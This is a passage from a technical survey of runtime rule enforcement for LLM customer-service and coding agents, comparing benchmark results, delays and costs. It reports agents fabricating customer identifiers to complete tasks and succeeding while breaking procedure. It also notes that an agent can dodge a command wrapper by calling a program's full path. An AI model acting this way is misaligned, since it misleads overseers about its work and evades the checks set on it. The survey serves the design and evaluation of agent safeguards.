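| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, so the verifier can't have caused the low rate, but it also made few tasks safe. Overall completion hardly changed. Sessions with a rejection and no other trouble succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for sessions without any rejection or tool error. The rule that lets a third attempt through made almost no difference, since it applied in only 28 sessions and just one of those succeeded. "Tax" is therefore a misleading name for the verifier's effect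 on task completion.

The 94% comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B in retail, and is hard to reconcile with the other figures for that setting. In 93.7% of its retail sessions, the model used a customer or order identifier that it had made up or that nothing in the session supported. The verifier can't have been stopping such actions, since Sah and colleagues count only 157 interventions in the 345 retail sessions it supervised. It let them through because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for data, and the agents invented identifiers in those searches. In one session without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

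The audit used to judge safety may also have been too strict. It flagged identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which, read literally, includes a postcode the customer typed correctly. At most 26.4% of GPT-OSS-20B's airline service sessions contained a violation, but these included nearly every successful session. Either the agent could finish tasks only by breaking the rules, or the audit counted something necessary for finishing them as a violation.

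### Why the two results differ

The tasks and models account for part of the difference. On SOPBench the agent completed 91% of permitted requests without a guard, whereas on τ-bench the two small models completed between 5% and 29%. The simulated customer on τ-bench reveals information gradually, so more can go wrong.

But small models can do better than this on τ-bench. With Agent-C's gate in place, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the same 115 retail tasks without breaking Agent-C's rules. Kamath and colleagues used different violation rules, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for model size to explain.

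The checker probably matters more. ContrAgent and Agent-C apply exact tests to calls and their arguments. Sah and colleagues instead asked a small model to find the mistakes of an identical model, and their instruction exempted the most common mistake. They reach a similar conclusion and propose a program that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session.

Exact tests still need rules that fit the work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay study in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. One of that study's two benchmarks was AgentDojo, where ContrAgent's fitted rules interfered with 0.8% of the legitimate work. If the shop hands every wrongly blocked session to staff at $5 each, a 0.8% rate costs it $400 a month on 10,000 sessions. A 29.3% rate costs $14,650, so the gate would save money only if it prevented at least 147 wrong $100 refunds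 a month.

A third possible reason is the information a refusal gives the agent. ContrAgent can specify the required next action, and Sah and colleagues' verifier sometimes did too. In one airline session, its refusal included an instruction to verify the customer's identity, either by passport or by email and postcode, and the agent did so and finished the task. In the sessions with three rejections in a row, the verifier repeated the same reason and the agent stayed stuck. Sah and colleagues conclude that a refusal should come with a route to a permitted outcome, which is also the idea behind Soteria's plans. Neither their experiment nor the SOPBench test varied the message alone, so how much of the difference it explains is unknown.

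### Successes that broke procedure

A comparison of completion rates also favours the agent without a gate, because benchmarks often count a task as done whatever the agent did along the way. Xiao and colleagues used their contracts to rescore 4,464 recorded sessions from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which looks only at the final state of the database. Each model attempted each task four times. The first number in each cell is the share of tasks with the right outcome on all four attempts. The second also requires that no attempt broke any of 37 rules:

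| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% / 0.0% | 36.0% / 0.0% | 25.4% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% / 46.5% | 40.0% / 28.0% | 19.3% / 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.6% / 13.2% | 26.0% / 14.0% | 17.5% / 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% / 41.2% | 38.0% / 30.0% | 26.3% / 12.3% |

Claude's zeros come from the ban on combining a message and a tool call in one turn. Without that rule, its second numbers are 59%, 26% and 19%, so its retail work was almost free of violations. A more serious violation occurred in telecom, where o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the sessions that τ²-bench counted as successes.

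For the three models other than Claude, about a third of the reliable successes no longer count once the agent must also follow procedure. If the shop's agent completes 50% of its cases without a gate and 45% with one, some of the 50% could be refunds issued without approval. The gate may not have reduced the number of cases completed within the rules, which is the number the shop should compare. Similarly, on SOPBench, the agent without rules probably owed part of its 91% to skipping steps that the gate made ContrAgent's agent carry out.

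### Delay and computing costs

Exact tests take almost no time. Xiao and colleagues timed ContrAgent on a laptop:

| Benchmark | Contracts checked per call | Median delay | Slowest 1% of calls, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | 38 to 65 | 0.10 ms | 0.27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 8 to 14 | 0.16 ms | 0.93 ms |
| τ²-bench | 43 | 0.59 ms | 1.38 ms |

The number of contracts doesn't determine the delay. The AgentDojo contracts were slower than the SOPBench ones, despite being fewer, probably because they compare each call's target with everything the tools have returned.

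For comparison, Xiao and colleagues say a classifier that looks for injected instructions takes about 50 ms per call, the guardrail LlamaFirewall about 100 ms, and a language model that filters the available tools about 500 ms. These are round figures that they didn't measure in the same test, but the gap is a factor of 300 or more.

On SOPBench, ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical task that took 1.96 seconds without it. At 0.1 ms per check, a task would need well over a thousand checks to account for that delay, so most of the extra time must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the agent trying again after a refusal. The language-model guard added 1.34 seconds, and putting the rules in the prompt added 0.905 seconds.

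Bhardwaj reports that AgentAssert, ABC's monitor, takes less than 10 ms per action. This includes comparing values with thresholds, updating the scores and sending notifications, but not running the models that produce the values. In the live trial, producing those values required a separate call to the judge at every turn, and Bhardwaj says a call to a leading model typically takes 1 to 3 seconds. For a contract with 100 constraints, the paper gives both under 10 ms and under 25 ms, a trivial difference compared with the time for a single judge call.

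The shop's three hard constraints need only exact tests, so the customer won't notice the delay. The soft constraints take longer to check. Suppose the agent takes 2 seconds to write a reply, a judge takes half a second to assess it, and one reply in five needs a rewrite, which the judge assesses again. The average reply then arrives 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1 second later. If the shop sends replies first and judges them afterwards, customers avoid the extra wait but see the bad replies.

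Guards that use language models also cost money. In Sah and colleagues' study, the guarded set-up used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, usage rose from 32,100 to 83,300 tokens per retail session. The planner accounted for some of the increase, but no set-up had a planner without a verifier, so their separate contributions are unknown.

Enforcement can raise the cost per task but lower the cost per success. When He and colleagues tested Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, the cost per task rose from $0.37 to $0.64, but enough additional tasks succeeded that the cost per success fell from $0.80 to about $0.71. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, however, the cost per success more than doubled, from $0.09 to $0.21.

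### When two layers of safeguards collide

The largest loss of legitimate work in the ABC trial came from a content filter outside the contract, applied by Microsoft's cloud platform, which hosted the models. After Bhardwaj added the contract's rules to the prompt, the stricter version of the filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate financial-advice sessions. Phrases such as "prohibited", "session termination" and "violated constraints" had accumulated in the text and triggered the filter, even though the text described good behaviour.

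Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and reworded the rules. Bhardwaj concludes that ABC achieves equal or better compliance under this filter, with no false blocking. But all four main experiments used the less restrictive filter, so they contain no comparison that could support this claim.

Keeping the rules out of the prompt only partly avoids the problem, because a gate's refusals also enter the text the model reads. Ten messages about violated constraints in one session might set off the same filter. The shop should run ordinary sessions through the complete system, including some where the gate refuses a call, and repeat this whenever the platform changes its filter. It should also log which layer stopped a session, because staff may otherwise spend days loosening a contract that didn't cause the stop.

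### Coding agents and their instruction files

Coding agents make it easier to enforce rules without losing tasks, since most of their mistakes are still drafts. According to Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, more than 60,000 public code repositories contain an instruction file for agents, with rules such as "use pnpm, not npm". ContextCov turns these files into programs that check the agent's work:

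- For rules about commands, a small wrapper intercepts the command before it runs.
- For rules about style, a program searches the structure of the code for forbidden patterns.
- For rules about architecture, a program maps which parts of the code depend on which others.
- For rules that need an understanding of intent, a language model judges the change, and its verdict only produces a warning.

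The last choice is sensible given how many permitted requests failed under the language-model guard on SOPBench. But the wrapper works only if the system finds it before the real program, so an agent can bypass it by calling the real program by its full path.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 repositories and gave every method up to five rounds of feedback. Compliance with the rules was 88.3% with ContextCov, 67.0% when the agent only had the instructions in its prompt, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work. So exact error messages with a file name and line number helped, while review by a model did worse than no review. ContextCov's feedback also cost 3.4 times less than the model's, and Sharma reports that the agent's fixes still worked. Bug fixing suits this approach because the agent can correct a misplaced file before anybody uses it, but it can't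 correct a refund before it takes effect.

### Keeping the rules current

The first version of a contract can be quick to write. In a few hours per benchmark, He and colleagues produced sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas. But a shop's policies change, unlike a benchmark's, so its contract needs updating.

ContextCov reduces this work by giving each rule an identifier computed from its text and the headings above it. When someone edits the instruction file, ContextCov regenerates only the checks whose identifiers have changed. The headings matter because "use pytest" under "Backend" is a different rule from the same words under "Database". ContextCov can't detect changes outside the file, so if a developer renames a folder without updating the instructions, the old check stays in place and may no longer match anything.

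The shop has the same problem, since most changes affect only part of a contract:

| What changes | What the shop has to redo |
|---|---|
| The refund limit rises to $250 | One number, then the test for contradictions |
| The refund tool gets a new name | The code that fills in the fields, or every formula that names the tool |
| The agent runs on a new model | Recovery rates and the recovery window; the exact rules can stay |
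| The judge runs on a new model | Thresholds and false-alarm rates |
| The platform updates its filter | Trial runs of ordinary sessions |

Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence for the third row, because they applied one set of contracts to recordings from 23 models without rewriting it. Rules about tools and amounts therefore stay useful longer than rules based on scores. Renaming a tool is the most dangerous change, because a rule about a tool that no longer exists never fails, so the log shows no violations of it.

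### Blocking, recovery and logging compared

The shop doesn't have to use the same response for every rule. The entries below assume that the rules fit the work. The entry for tasks lost to soft recovery is a judgement, because the experiments in this section didn't measure them.

| Response | Harm prevented | Tasks lost | Delay | Author's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocking | The forbidden act itself, if a rule describes it and no route bypasses the gate | About 1 point on SOPBench with exact tests, 67 points with a language-model guard | Around 1 ms or less for exact tests, roughly 50 to 500 ms for models, plus the agent's next attempt | High: precise rules, a gate on every route, and regular tests for false blocks |
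| Soft recovery | Further bad replies, and the first one too if the monitor checks drafts | Probably few, mostly when a case goes to staff | One call to a judge per reply, and another model call for each rewrite | High: a repair for each constraint, thresholds, and a recovery window |
| Logging | None in the current session, but staff can prevent repeats | None | None for the customer if the check runs afterwards | Lower: the rules, and somebody who reads the log |
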